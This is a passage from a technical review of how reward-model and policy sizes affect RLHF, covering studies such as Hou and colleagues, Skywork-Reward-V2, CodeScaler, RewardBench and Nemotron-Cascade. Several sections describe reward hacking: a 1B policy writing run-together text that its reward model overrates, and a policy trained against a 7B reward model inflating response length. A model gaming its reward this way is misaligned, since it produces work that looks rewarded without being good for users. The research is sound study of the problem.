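Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether adapters work equally well at different sizes. The Google researchers used three PaLM 2 models, called XXS, XS and S from smallest to largest, and trained each with and without adapters. For reward models with adapters of rank 4, accuracy was:

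| Reward model | Training | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries | Operating a device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XXS | Full | 80.2% | 75.4% | 84.4% |
| XXS | Adapters | 77.8% | 73.2% | 85.8% |
| XS | Full | 82.0% | 78.1% | 88.6% |
| XS | Adapters | 81.8% | 76.8% | 89.7% |
| S | Full | 83.2% | 78.7% | 93.1% |
| S | Adapters | 82.2% | 79.7% | 91.2% |

Sidahmed and colleagues conclude that adapters fall slightly short of full training at the smallest model size and match it at the largest. The two text tasks support this, but on the device task, adapters did better than full training in the smallest model and worse in the largest. All the differences are under three points, so some may be noise.

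For policies, the shortfall at the smallest size comes almost entirely from one task. A larger PaLM 2 model compared each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with those of an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 S, and preferred the policy's this often:

| Policy | After SFT | After full RLHF | After RLHF with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| XXS | 16.0% | 48.4% | 31.7% |
| XS | 33.6% | 77.7% | 79.5% |
| S | 50% | 87% | 86.5% |

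The 17-point gap at XXS is large, but on the other four text and device tasks the adapters came within three points of full training. A group could reasonably use adapters on a mid-sized model, but on a very small one it should compare them with full training.

The table also shows the effect of policy size, since Sidahmed and colleagues used the same reward model for all three policies. Larger policies wrote better summaries after full RLHF, though the middle-sized one gained the most. On harmlessness, all three finished between 96% and 97%, so the test showed no benefit from extra size.

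Adapters saved less memory here than simple arithmetic predicts. Policy runs still used 74% to 80% of the usual peak memory, presumably because activations took up much of it. Adapters saved more in reward-model training, which used 43% to 74% of the usual peak.

### Reasons for choosing a size in 2025 and 2026

Recent projects still choose sizes for practical reasons. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an existing 8B reward model because the project decided not to collect new human labels. *RRC* (2026), a study of how to turn written judgments into rewards, trained 3B and 8B reward models on 40,500 comparisons. The reward models in both projects are well within the size range that academic groups used in 2023. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) is unusual among company projects in testing reward models from 7B to 72B with the same RLHF recipe.

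Generation has taken up a larger share of training time as models write longer reasoning before they answer. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) trained an 8B model and a 30B model that uses only about 3B of its parameters for each token. In the main reinforcement-learning stage, generation took 81% of the time in each step for the 8B model and 87% for the 30B model. For the 30B model, a few responses that ran to the 16,384-token limit took up most of the generation time. The stage used 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 with failed attempts, while continued pretraining, SFT and preference training together used 327. Its rewards came from checking answers, so none of these GPU-hours went to a reward model.

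The size ratio is also harder to define than it was for InstructGPT. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek used GRPO to train a separate expert model for each area, such as mathematics or coding, with reward models tailored to that area, and then distilled the experts into a single model. This final policy never trains directly against those reward models, so comparing its size with theirs would provide little evidence of whether they were large enough.

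For many of the best-known models, outsiders can't calculate the ratio of reward-model size to policy size. OpenAI published the sizes of its InstructGPT models in 2022 but withheld GPT-4's a year later, citing competition and safety. Anthropic's 2022 papers gave the size of every model in the series, but the company has not published sizes for Claude, and Google does not give parameter counts for its main Gemini models. The adapter experiment has the same problem because Google identified the PaLM 2 models only as XXS, XS and S. A group with a 3B model can't tell whether its model is closer to the size where adapters fell short or to the sizes where they worked.

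## 2024: Open tests of larger policies and larger reward models

In 2024, two groups published experiments and disclosed their model sizes. One used open models to repeat OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work and released the results of every run, including the failures. The other, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company Zhipu, trained policies with up to 200B parameters, far larger than most academic groups could afford to train.

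### OpenAI's summaries again, at three sizes

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarise Reddit posts. As in OpenAI's experiment, the policy, reward model and value model in each run were the same size. The researchers used one learning rate throughout and trained each size with four random seeds, so they could see how much results vary between seeds as well as between sizes.

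GPT-3.5 judged the models' summaries against human-written ones. The win rate rose with model size, and the best 6.9B policy won nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8B and 6.9B policies also did better than OpenAI's released 1.3B model.

In two of the 1B runs, the summaries won less than 20% of the time, and some ran words together without spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedme". The KL divergence from the starting policy had reached about 50 in one run and 85 in the other. With the penalty constant at 0.05, this subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points from the reward, but the 1B reward model scored the run-together text so highly that the total was still high. Gao and colleagues associated this kind of overoptimization with small reward models. Because the policy was also 1B, the experiment can't show which model's size contributed more to the failure.

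A 1B model can still benefit from RLHF. Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) reused the SFT and reward models from this experiment but replaced PPO with RLOO. Like GRPO, RLOO uses the other responses to the same prompt in place of a value model. GPT-4 preferred the 1B policy's summaries to the human-written ones 40.1% of the time, compared with 21.3% before RLHF. The 6.9B policy reached 78.7%.

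Huang and colleagues also tested the reward models on their own:

| Test | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with labelers on Reddit summaries | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Agrees with labelers on news summaries | 62.7% | 66.5% | 68.6% |
| Agrees with GPT-3.5 | About 37% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

On Reddit summaries, accuracy rose by about 2.2 percentage points for each doubling in size, close to the 1.8 that OpenAI measured in 2020. Accuracy varied by less than half a point between seeds, so the differences between sizes are real. The 1B model agreed with GPT-3.5 just 37% of the time, so a policy trained against it was likely to do badly with GPT-3.5 as the judge. This low agreement is strange, because two judges that both usually agree with people would normally agree with each other.

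The advantage of larger reward models also depended on which summaries they compared. In one batch of comparisons, the 1B model was right 50.8% of the time, about chance, while the 6.9B model was right 65.3% of the time. In another batch, the 1B model did best, with 77.1% against 74.5%. A small test set could therefore rank the sizes in almost any order.

The researchers also trained the same Pythia models with DPO. At all three sizes and with every seed, the resulting policies judged summaries less accurately than ordinary reward models of the same size. One possible reason is that an ordinary reward model can change its score through a single output layer, whereas a DPO policy has to change the probabilities of many tokens. A 7B DPO policy may therefore get less accurate guidance than a 7B policy trained against a separate 7B reward model.

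### Two reward models for the same 9B policy

The Pythia experiment can't separate the effects of policy size and reward-model size because the two grew together. Hou and colleagues varied them separately, training more than 20 models with 9B, about 32B or about 200B parameters.

Their reward models learned from two kinds of label. Chat made up about 40% of the data, and its labels showed which of two responses people (or some other source of feedback) preferred. Maths and code made up about 30% each, and their labels showed whether the answer was correct.

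In one test, the researchers trained a 9B policy with PPO against reward models of two sizes, sampling four responses per prompt:

| Benchmark | Before RLHF | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths) | 48.2 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 21.0 | 24.0 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 85.3 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
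| MMLU (exam questions) | 71.4 | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| Average | 50.7 | 52.3 | 53.5 |

Hou and colleagues call the benefit of a larger reward model modest, which is fair for a 1.2-point increase in the five-test average. But two of the tests left little room for gains from RLHF, because the policy already scored 85.3 on GSM8K and MMLU mostly tests knowledge from pretraining. On the other three, the average gain was 2.8 points with the 9B reward model and 4.5 with the 32B one, so the larger reward model increased the gain by more than half.

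Sampling more responses made up for part of the difference. With 16 responses per prompt, the five-test average was 53.0 with the 9B reward model and 53.6 with the 32B one. With GRPO, the averages were 53.1 and 53.9.

The 9B reward model with 16 responses still did slightly worse than the 32B reward model with four. It probably also used more compute, since four times as many responses require roughly four times as much generation and training, while a larger frozen reward model adds only to the compute used for scoring. With PPO, the value model may grow too. Hou and colleagues recommend a larger reward model as cost-effective.

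The reward models helped much more in best-of-N sampling than in PPO training. As the researchers generated more responses and used the reward model to select the best one, scores on the reasoning tests rose well above those of policies trained with the same number of responses per prompt. The reward model could evidently identify good answers that the policy did not yet produce reliably.

Some of this gap exists because best-of-N gets many attempts at each test question and the trained policy gets one. Still, a reward model that scores better in best-of-N tests won't necessarily improve the trained policy by as much.

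### Where the smaller reward model did better

AlignBench tests general chat in Chinese. Hou and colleagues left out its maths and reasoning questions, so the remaining questions were closer to ordinary human preference than the other benchmarks were. On these questions, the 9B policy scored clearly higher after training against the 9B reward model than against the 32B one. Sampling 16 responses per prompt also lowered the score significantly.

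The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the larger reward model overfitted noise in the preference data. This is plausible because one person's choice between two chat responses is a much noisier label than a correct answer to a maths problem. One test would be to have several people label the same comparisons and see whether the 32B reward model did better with the cleaner labels.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) later found a similar split between tasks when they studied reward models alone. In *WorldPM*, they trained models from 1.5B to 72B parameters on about 15 million comparisons taken from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Larger models did better on tests with a right answer or with deliberately flawed responses, but size made no consistent difference on tests of subjective preference.

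Wang and colleagues suggest instead that style influenced their reward models less as training scaled up, while some of the subjective tests favoured long or elaborate responses. A reward model could then score worse on such a test because it had become less biased. The lower AlignBench score might have a similar cause, and if so, it would not mean that people were worse off with the larger reward model. But Wang and colleagues found no trend with size, whereas the smaller reward model had a clear advantage on AlignBench, so style may not fully explain the AlignBench result.

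Nobody has shown that the 9B reward model's advantage would hold in a second training run or with a panel of human judges. But the result shows that a lab can't assume a reward model chosen for its performance on maths and code will also be the best one for chat.

### Larger policies gained less

Hou and colleagues then kept the reward model fixed at 32B and varied the size of the policy. The average gain on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench fell from 4.4% with a 9B policy to 1.9% with a 200B policy. These are percentage points, since the 9B policy's average rose from 32.3 to 36.8 in the run shown above.

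The researchers consider this the more worrying of their results. They also saw an early plateau when they trained on more prompts, and they concluded from the two results that RLHF doesn't scale as well as pretraining.

The 200B policy probably still finished ahead of the 9B policy, though Hou and colleagues don't give the larger policies' scores. It gained 1.9 points, so it would have passed the 9B policy's final score of 36.8 if it started above 34.9, only 2.6 points higher than the 9B policy's starting score. A model 22 times as large should easily start that far ahead. In other experiments, the larger policy has usually finished ahead. For example, Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies reached higher ratings from their gold judge in creative writing.

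The harder question is why the gain shrank, and there are at least five possible reasons.

Benchmark ceilings probably explain some of the decline in gains from the 9B policy to the 200B policy, but not all of it. The 9B policy eliminated about 6.5% of its errors. For the 200B policy's 1.9-point gain to eliminate the same share, that policy would have had to start at about 71%. For the two gains to be equal on the log-odds scale that Bradley–Terry uses, it would have had to start at about 88%. Leading chat models of 2024 scored well below that on GPQA.

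The gain may have shrunk partly because the reward model was too weak for the larger policies. The 32B reward model was more than three times the size of the smallest policy but less than a sixth the size of the largest. However, Hou and colleagues also used a 200B reward model, and the gain still shrank as the policy grew, so a reward model smaller than the policy can't be the only cause.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses a policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. The minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so training with the same reward model can be fast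 for one policy and slow for another. If most of the 200B policy's answers were good, their scores may have been close together.

Hou and colleagues rescaled the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which should counteract this problem. When a prompt has two responses, a reward difference of 0.01 points then counts as much as a difference of 1 point. But rescaling also enlarges random errors in the rewards, which make up a larger share of the difference when the responses are almost equally good.

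The experiments used the same training settings for every size. This makes the comparison simple, but the settings may have suited the 9B policy better. In the 2022 overoptimization experiments, the larger policy moved less from its starting point in the same number of steps. If that happened here too, the 200B policy might have gained more from longer training or a higher learning rate.

Hou and colleagues report no repeat runs with different seeds. On a test of 400 questions, a score near 30% has a standard error of about 2.3 points from the choice of questions alone, and the whole decline from the smallest policy to the largest is 2.5 points. The decline is probably not all noise, because averaging three tests and asking every model the same questions reduces this error, and the decline was consistent across policy sizes. But its magnitude is very uncertain.

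Some of their other results also look noisy. They trained reward models that score each step of a maths solution instead of only the final answer. At 9B, these did better than ordinary reward models on LiveCodeBench and worse on GPQA. At 32B, the results were reversed.

### Does the gain usually shrink?

The evidence from other experiments is mixed. In 2022, OpenAI's 6B policy gained less than its 1.2B policy. Anthropic's policies from 13M to 52B all gained about the same on a Bradley–Terry scale. In 2024, Google trained three PaLM 2 policies with one reward model. Their win rates for summaries after full RLHF correspond to gains on the same scale of 1.59 points for the smallest policy, 1.93 for the middle one and 1.90 for the largest.

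These experiments measured preference, while Hou and colleagues found the shrinking gain on maths, science and programming questions. Their reward model had learned to predict correctness on maths and code, so the result may apply more to training a model to reason than to training it to please people. The AlignBench result shows that size can affect the two differently.

Research on reinforcement learning for maths gives some idea of what to expect on such tasks. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models learned more from each example and each unit of compute. This advantage levelled off as models grew, but there was no inverse scaling.

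In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), researchers trained a 1B and a 4B model from scratch on the same 50 billion tokens, then applied reinforcement learning and tested them on MATH. The 4B model scored higher before reinforcement learning but gained little more from it than the 1B model did. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the 1B model's pretraining increased the gain much more than quadrupling its size did.

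This kind of comparison isn't possible with most model families, because their larger and smaller models may differ in training data as well as size. The 9B and 200B policies in Hou and colleagues' experiment may have learned different amounts of maths before RLHF, and a model that has already learned more has less to gain from it.

The plateau with more prompts may also have causes that a lab can fix. Hou and colleagues trained on more than 200,000 prompts and found that the reward kept rising after scores on most reasoning tests had levelled off. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes poor scaling to policies exploiting the reward model and to a loss of variety in their responses. To address these problems, the researchers combined a generative reward model with programs that check answers to reasoning problems, and selected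 training prompts more carefully. If this explanation is right, a larger policy trained on a more reliable reward could keep improving for longer.

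## 2025–2026: Small reward models that score well on benchmarks

Few groups have the compute to train policies against several reward models, as Hou and colleagues did. Running a reward model on a benchmark, a fixed set of responses whose quality is already known, takes much less. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *RewardBench 2* that their benchmark takes about 8 minutes for an 8B reward model and 30 minutes for a 70B one. In 2025, an open 8B reward model overtook the best open 70B models on such benchmarks.

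### How the benchmarks work

*RewardBench* (2024), the most widely used benchmark, pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt. The prompts cover chat, safety and reasoning. A reward model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it rates the better response higher, so guessing gets 50%.

In many such benchmarks, a strong model wrote the better response and a weak model the worse one, so a reward model could score well just by recognising the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) mostly used GPT-4o to write both responses and put a subtle error in one. In one example, an 8B reward model gave 4.48 to a sentence correctly saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement". A longer version of the wrong answer got 4.66.

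RM-Bench has a short, a detailed and a formatted version of every response. In the hard comparisons, the wrong response has the more elaborate style. Skywork AI's 8B reward model got 89.0% of the easy comparisons right but only 46.6% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. NVIDIA's 340B reward model had a similar overall average (69.5%, against 70.1% for the 8B model) but got 56.1% of the hard comparisons right. The two models had different training data, so size may not explain the difference on hard comparisons.

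RewardBench 2 usually has one correct response and three wrong ones for each prompt, and the reward model has to score the correct one highest. Random guessing scores 25%. A model that gets 80% of single comparisons right would pass about 51% of these prompts if its errors were independent ($0.8^3 = 0.512$). Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

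Accuracy on these benchmarks measures whether a reward model ranks responses correctly. Except in the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, it doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. The responses come mostly from models other than the policy a lab wants to train.

### Better data for small reward models

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models with 0.6B to 8B parameters. They started from 40 million existing comparisons, many with unreliable labels, and kept 26 million.

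The selection had two stages. In the first, people checked labels using search engines and other tools, and language models labelled similar comparisons using the human decisions as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the results, collected more comparisons like the ones it got wrong, and repeated this eight times. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered the remaining millions of comparisons without human help. People fully checked fewer than 500,000 comparisons.

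The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks, including the three above:

| Reward model | Size | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork model, from Llama 3.1 | 8B | 69.1 |
| INF-ORM, the best older open model | 70B | 73.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Qwen3 | 0.6B | 70.9 |
| | 1.7B | 75.2 |
| | 4B | 77.8 |
| | 8B | 79.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Llama 3.2 | 1B | 72.3 |
| | 3B | 77.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Llama 3.1 | 8B | 85.8 |

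The 1.7B model beat the older 70B model on average and on five of the seven benchmarks. The best estimate of what the new data and training added is about 17 points, which comes from comparing the two 8B models built on Llama 3.1.

Data quality mattered more than quantity. Adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons didn't improve on the starting reward model, while about 290,000 filtered ones were enough for an early 8B version to outscore the older 70B models. Human checking also helped. After eight rounds, reward models trained with human-guided labels averaged up to 83, compared with about 74 when language models and a reward model did the filtering alone.

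Size still helped when the data was the same. The 8B Qwen3 model scored 8.4 points higher than the 0.6B one. On a private set of human comparisons, the 1.7B model agreed with people 71.0% of the time, the 4B model 75.6% and the Llama-based 8B model 81.2%. Liu, Zeng and colleagues did not train a 70B model on their data because of the cost, so we don't know how much better it would have done.

The 1.7B model also did poorly on Ties, the part of RewardBench 2 made up of questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score all the right answers about equally and clearly above the wrong ones. The 1.7B model scored 48.7 on Ties, against 86.2 for the older 70B model. Their overall scores were 68.3 and 76.5, but without Ties the 70B model's lead shrinks from 8.2 points to 2.3.

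### A 1.7B reward model for programming

Reinforcement learning for code usually runs each program on a set of tests and rewards it if it passes. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to replace the tests. They first used test results to train a Qwen3 8B policy on 24,000 problems with reliable tests, and kept the programs it wrote during training. A program that passed every test counted as better than one that failed any. This gave 52,574 comparisons with much cleaner labels than human preferences usually provide.

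They then trained a fresh copy of the same policy against reward models of different sizes. Its average score on four coding benchmarks was 24.96 before reinforcement learning and 37.01 after training with real tests. The table shows how it did with each reward model, along with two cheaper ways to evaluate the reward models:

| Reward model | Trained policy | Best-of-8 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
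| CodeScaler 1.7B | 35.40 | 38.16 | 78.83 |
| CodeScaler 4B | 37.20 | 39.82 | 82.86 |
| CodeScaler 8B | 38.56 | 44.15 | 84.05 |
| AceCodeRM 7B | 33.19 | 40.48 | 72.20 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (Qwen3) | 29.33 | 41.17 | 81.46 |

Within the CodeScaler series, the larger model did better on every measure. Across the three series, the ranking depended on the measure. Skywork's 8B model beat CodeScaler's 1.7B model on RM-Bench and in best-of-8 sampling, but the policy trained against the Skywork model finished six points lower than the one trained against CodeScaler's. When the researchers added 20,000 more problems, training against the Skywork model collapsed and responses grew very long.

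Part of CodeScaler's advantage came from how the researchers processed the rewards. They gave a reward of zero to any response without a single, valid block of code, and made all other rewards positive. Doing the same for the Skywork model raised its policy's average by about 2.7 points, to 32.0. In a fairer comparison, the 1.7B model would still lead the Skywork model, but its 2.2-point lead over AceCodeRM might disappear, because AceCodeRM seems to have gone without this processing.

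CodeScaler had also learned from programs written by the same kind of policy for the same problems. The 8B version also did slightly better than tests on two other sets of problems, so familiarity with the problems can't explain the whole benefit. But a 1.7B reward model trained on the policy's own mistakes has an advantage over a general-purpose 8B model.

### Which abilities improve with size

Besides comparing sizes, Wang and colleagues tracked how their 1.5B, 7B and 72B WorldPM reward models changed as the amount of data grew.

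All three models improved steadily with more data on tests that used responses with deliberate flaws, such as a well-written answer to the wrong question. Size mattered much more on tests with a right answer. The 1.5B model didn't improve on any of these. The 7B model improved a little on basic programming and following instructions but got worse on harder tests, including graduate-level science. The 72B model improved on all of them.

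On subjective tests, where the label is a person's or GPT-4's preference, more data didn't help at any size, and the 7B and 72B models did about equally well. Style was part of the reason. Some of these tests favour long responses, and larger reward models relied less on length. Early in training, a model was right 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer response, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. Further training raised the second figure. When the researchers corrected for length and formatting, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on human preferences, though still slightly worse on GPT-4's.

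Wang and colleagues also trained the 7B and 72B models further on a mixed set of about 800,000 comparisons. With the style correction, their accuracy was:

| Test | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 70.3% | 79.3% |
| Programming (RM-Bench) | 67.8% | 73.5% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 80.2% | 83.0% |
| Deliberately flawed responses | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| Users' votes in Chatbot Arena | 66.8% | 68.9% |
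| GPT-4's judgments of helpfulness | 79.3% | 80.9% |

A tenfold increase in size added nine points on exam questions but only about two on people's votes. This fits Meta's argument for Llama 2 that a reward model needs knowledge to recognise false statements.

Malik and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Llama 3.1 Instruct reward models on the same data. Going from 8B to 70B raised the RewardBench 2 average from 72.8 to 76.1. Factuality rose by 7 points, maths by 8 and Ties by 12, while safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions got slightly worse. They tried more training settings at 8B, which may have narrowed the gap.

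The choice of starting model mattered more than this increase in size. An 8B reward model scored 64.9 when it started from plain Llama 3.1 and 72.8 from the Instruct version. On maths, a 7B reward model from Qwen 2.5 scored 71.6, slightly above the 70B Llama model's 69.9. A size that works well in one model family may therefore be too small or larger than necessary in another.

### Why the right order is not enough

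Razin and colleagues proved that training is slower when a reward model gives responses nearly equal scores, even if it ranks them correctly.

Suppose that a policy answers every prompt with a good response half the time and a bad one half the time. Reward model A always gives the good response 0.51 and the bad one 0.49. Reward model B gives scores a full point apart, but on one prompt in five it has them the wrong way round. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, one update changes the log-odds of the good response by

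$$\eta \, p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{good}} - r_{\text{bad}})$$

where $p$ is its current probability and $\eta$ is the step size. With $p = 0.5$ and $\eta = 1$, the change is 0.005 for A. For B it is 0.25 on most prompts and −0.25 on the rest.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Good responses after one update | After very long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 50.1% | Near 100% |
| B | 80% | 53.7% | Near 80% |

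After one update, B's figure is an average of 56.2% on the prompts it gets right and 43.8% on the others. A lab does better with B if it trains briefly and with A if it trains for long enough.

Multiplying A's scores by 50 would solve the problem here, but it wouldn't always work in practice. A reward model might use most of its range to separate excellent responses from gibberish, neither of which the policy writes, and give almost the same score to all the responses the policy does write. GRPO's rescaling of scores for each prompt only partly solves this.

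Razin and colleagues tested this on a 2.8B policy, using another reward model as the gold standard. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. They also made a sixth by squeezing the gold scores together without changing their order. The table shows three of the six, with all scores on a common scale:

| Reward model | Variance of scores on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
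|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the gold reward more slowly than less accurate ones. Across the six reward models, the gain in gold reward after one pass over the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses, the accuracy that benchmarks normally measure. With only six reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate but unhelpful, the exact correlations mean little. Accuracy still mattered, because longer training against an inaccurate reward model can lead to overoptimization.

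The best reward model also depended on the policy when Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models with 2B to 8B parameters. One 2B model gave the most widely spread scores, and training against it produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate for the gold reward to rise as much. A benchmark gives each reward model one score regardless of the policy, so it can't be used to choose the best size for a particular policy.

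Best-of-N sampling is different because it only uses the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there.

### Benchmark scores and trained policies

Several groups have checked how well benchmark scores predict the results of training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared the benchmark scores of four reward models trained on different data with the results of the policies that PPO produced from them. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench, and neither was statistically significant.

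In larger tests, Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models using best-of-16 sampling and found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the chosen responses. They also used each of 17 reward models, all 8B, to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. This policy was fine-tuned from the base Llama 3.1 8B model and averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before PPO.

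| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from Tulu, trained on similar prompts to the policy's | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three weak ones from Tulu | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two from Tulu, trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

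The benchmark identified the bad reward models, but the nine good ones from Tulu produced almost equally good policies even though their scores differed by as much as 19 points. The 70B reward models led the 8B ones by only three or four points on RewardBench 2, so a lead that small might not improve a policy in this set-up either. It could still matter in longer training, where Gao and colleagues found larger reward models hold up better.

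The reward models trained from Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and did best in best-of-16 sampling, yet they barely improved the policy. In the clearest comparison, two reward models were trained with the same data, learning rate and number of passes. The one trained from Llama Instruct scored higher on the benchmark (72.9, against 67.9 for the one from Tulu), but the policy trained with it scored lower (54.5 against 60.4). Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same line of models as the policy. They advise labs to repeat a good reward model's training recipe on their own base model instead of downloading the finished one.

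This advice makes it harder to choose a reward model by size. For a lab with an 8B policy, the only available 70B reward model may come from another family and work less well than an 8B model built from the policy's own base.

The rule doesn't seem to hold everywhere, though. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained two policies against older and newer reward models and averaged the results on four chat benchmarks:

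| Reward model | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older Skywork, 8B (Llama) | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older Skywork, 27B (Gemma) | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4B (Qwen3) | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (Llama) | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The Llama-based reward model was also the best for the Qwen policy, and the reward models ranked in the same order as on their benchmark averages. The 4B model did better than the older 27B one, so the benefit of better data carried over from benchmarks to training. But the prompts came from the same collection as the new reward models' training data. This probably favoured those models, since Malik and colleagues found that a mismatch in prompts hurts results. The four tests here measured chat, whereas Malik and colleagues' nine included maths and factual knowledge.

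Of these studies, only CodeScaler trained policies against several sizes of one reward model, and it rewarded them for correct programs. Nemotron-Cascade and Raychev et al. also varied reward-model size in training and found gaps between benchmark accuracy and usefulness.

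## 2025–2026: Reward-model size tested inside policy training

The most direct way to measure the effect of a larger reward model is to train the same policy several times and change only the reward model. NVIDIA researchers did this with human preference data for *Nemotron-Cascade*, a December 2025 project that turned 8B and 14B Qwen3 base models into reasoning models. In 2026, Raychev and colleagues did it for creative writing with generative reward models ("judges"), and also varied the size of the policy.

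### Four reward models for one 7B policy

NVIDIA's researchers trained reward models from the 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 82,000 comparisons. A little over half came from people. For the rest, the researchers gave a stronger language model a slightly altered prompt to get an off-topic answer, then paired it with a good answer from a weaker model. A reward model therefore couldn't do well just by recognising the stronger model's style.

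They also tried two other starting models:

| Starting model | RewardBench | Hard chat questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.98 | 85.09 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 93.22 | 87.72 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93.56 | 89.04 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.15 | 89.69 |
| WorldPM 72B | 94.08 | 86.40 |
| Qwen3 14B, without reasoning | 91.72 | 87.94 |

The 72B Qwen2.5 model made about 40% fewer mistakes than the 7B one. The WorldPM model, already trained on millions of comparisons, was ahead early on, but the ordinary 72B model finished a point higher on this benchmark. The Qwen3 14B model scored slightly below a Qwen2.5 model half its size. The researchers suspect that Qwen3's training had concentrated on maths and code at the expense of general preferences.

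They then used each of the four Qwen2.5 reward models to train AceReason-Nemotron 7B, a policy already trained with reinforcement learning on maths and programming. Their main test was Arena-Hard, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses to difficult user requests with those of a fixed baseline model. A style-controlled version of the score corrects for length and formatting.

With style control, the policy trained against the 72B reward model did best. The policy trained against the 7B reward model scored much better without style control than with it, and its responses grew longer as its reward rose. It had evidently learned to earn reward partly by writing more. Response length was much more stable with the 72B reward model, which is consistent with tests of reward models on their own, where larger ones relied less on length.

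The 72B reward model also led to about 3 points higher accuracy on AIME 2025, or about one more of the maths competition's 30 problems, although RLHF used no maths prompts. In other runs with the 7B reward model, changing only the training technique moved the AIME score by 2 points, so the 3-point difference is suggestive at best. On programming tests, the choice of reward model changed scores by less than a point.

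Reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not always produce policies with higher Arena-Hard scores. All four reward models scored above 90 on RewardBench, and the researchers suspect that differences in that range matter less than how easily a policy can exploit the reward model. A harder benchmark might have predicted the results better.

### Stability with small and large reward models

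NVIDIA's early runs with the 7B reward model tended to collapse. The researchers used three techniques to delay this:

- They added a KL penalty.
- They averaged the loss within each response before averaging across responses. Averaging over all tokens at once gives a 4,000-token response ten times the weight of a 400-token one, while this method gives them equal weight.
- They limited the rewards to between −1 and 1. After rescaling each group's rewards as GRPO does, they applied the tanh function, which flattens extreme values. A response 2.5 standard deviations above the mean then gets a reward of 0.99, and one that is 1 standard deviation above gets 0.76. A single wildly overrated response therefore has less influence.

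The table shows the best point each run reached before collapsing. All three runs had the KL penalty.

| Training with the 7B reward model | Step | Arena-Hard | With style control | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averaged over tokens | 350 | 46.63 | 43.05 | 52.55 |
| Loss averaged within responses | 550 | 48.71 | 46.60 | 53.23 |
| Also with limited rewards | 950 | 50.78 | 45.76 | 51.20 |

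The techniques extended stable training against this reward model from 350 to 950 steps, but the last 400 steps mostly improved style. Over those steps, the Arena-Hard score rose by 2 points without style control and fell slightly with it, and the AIME score also fell.

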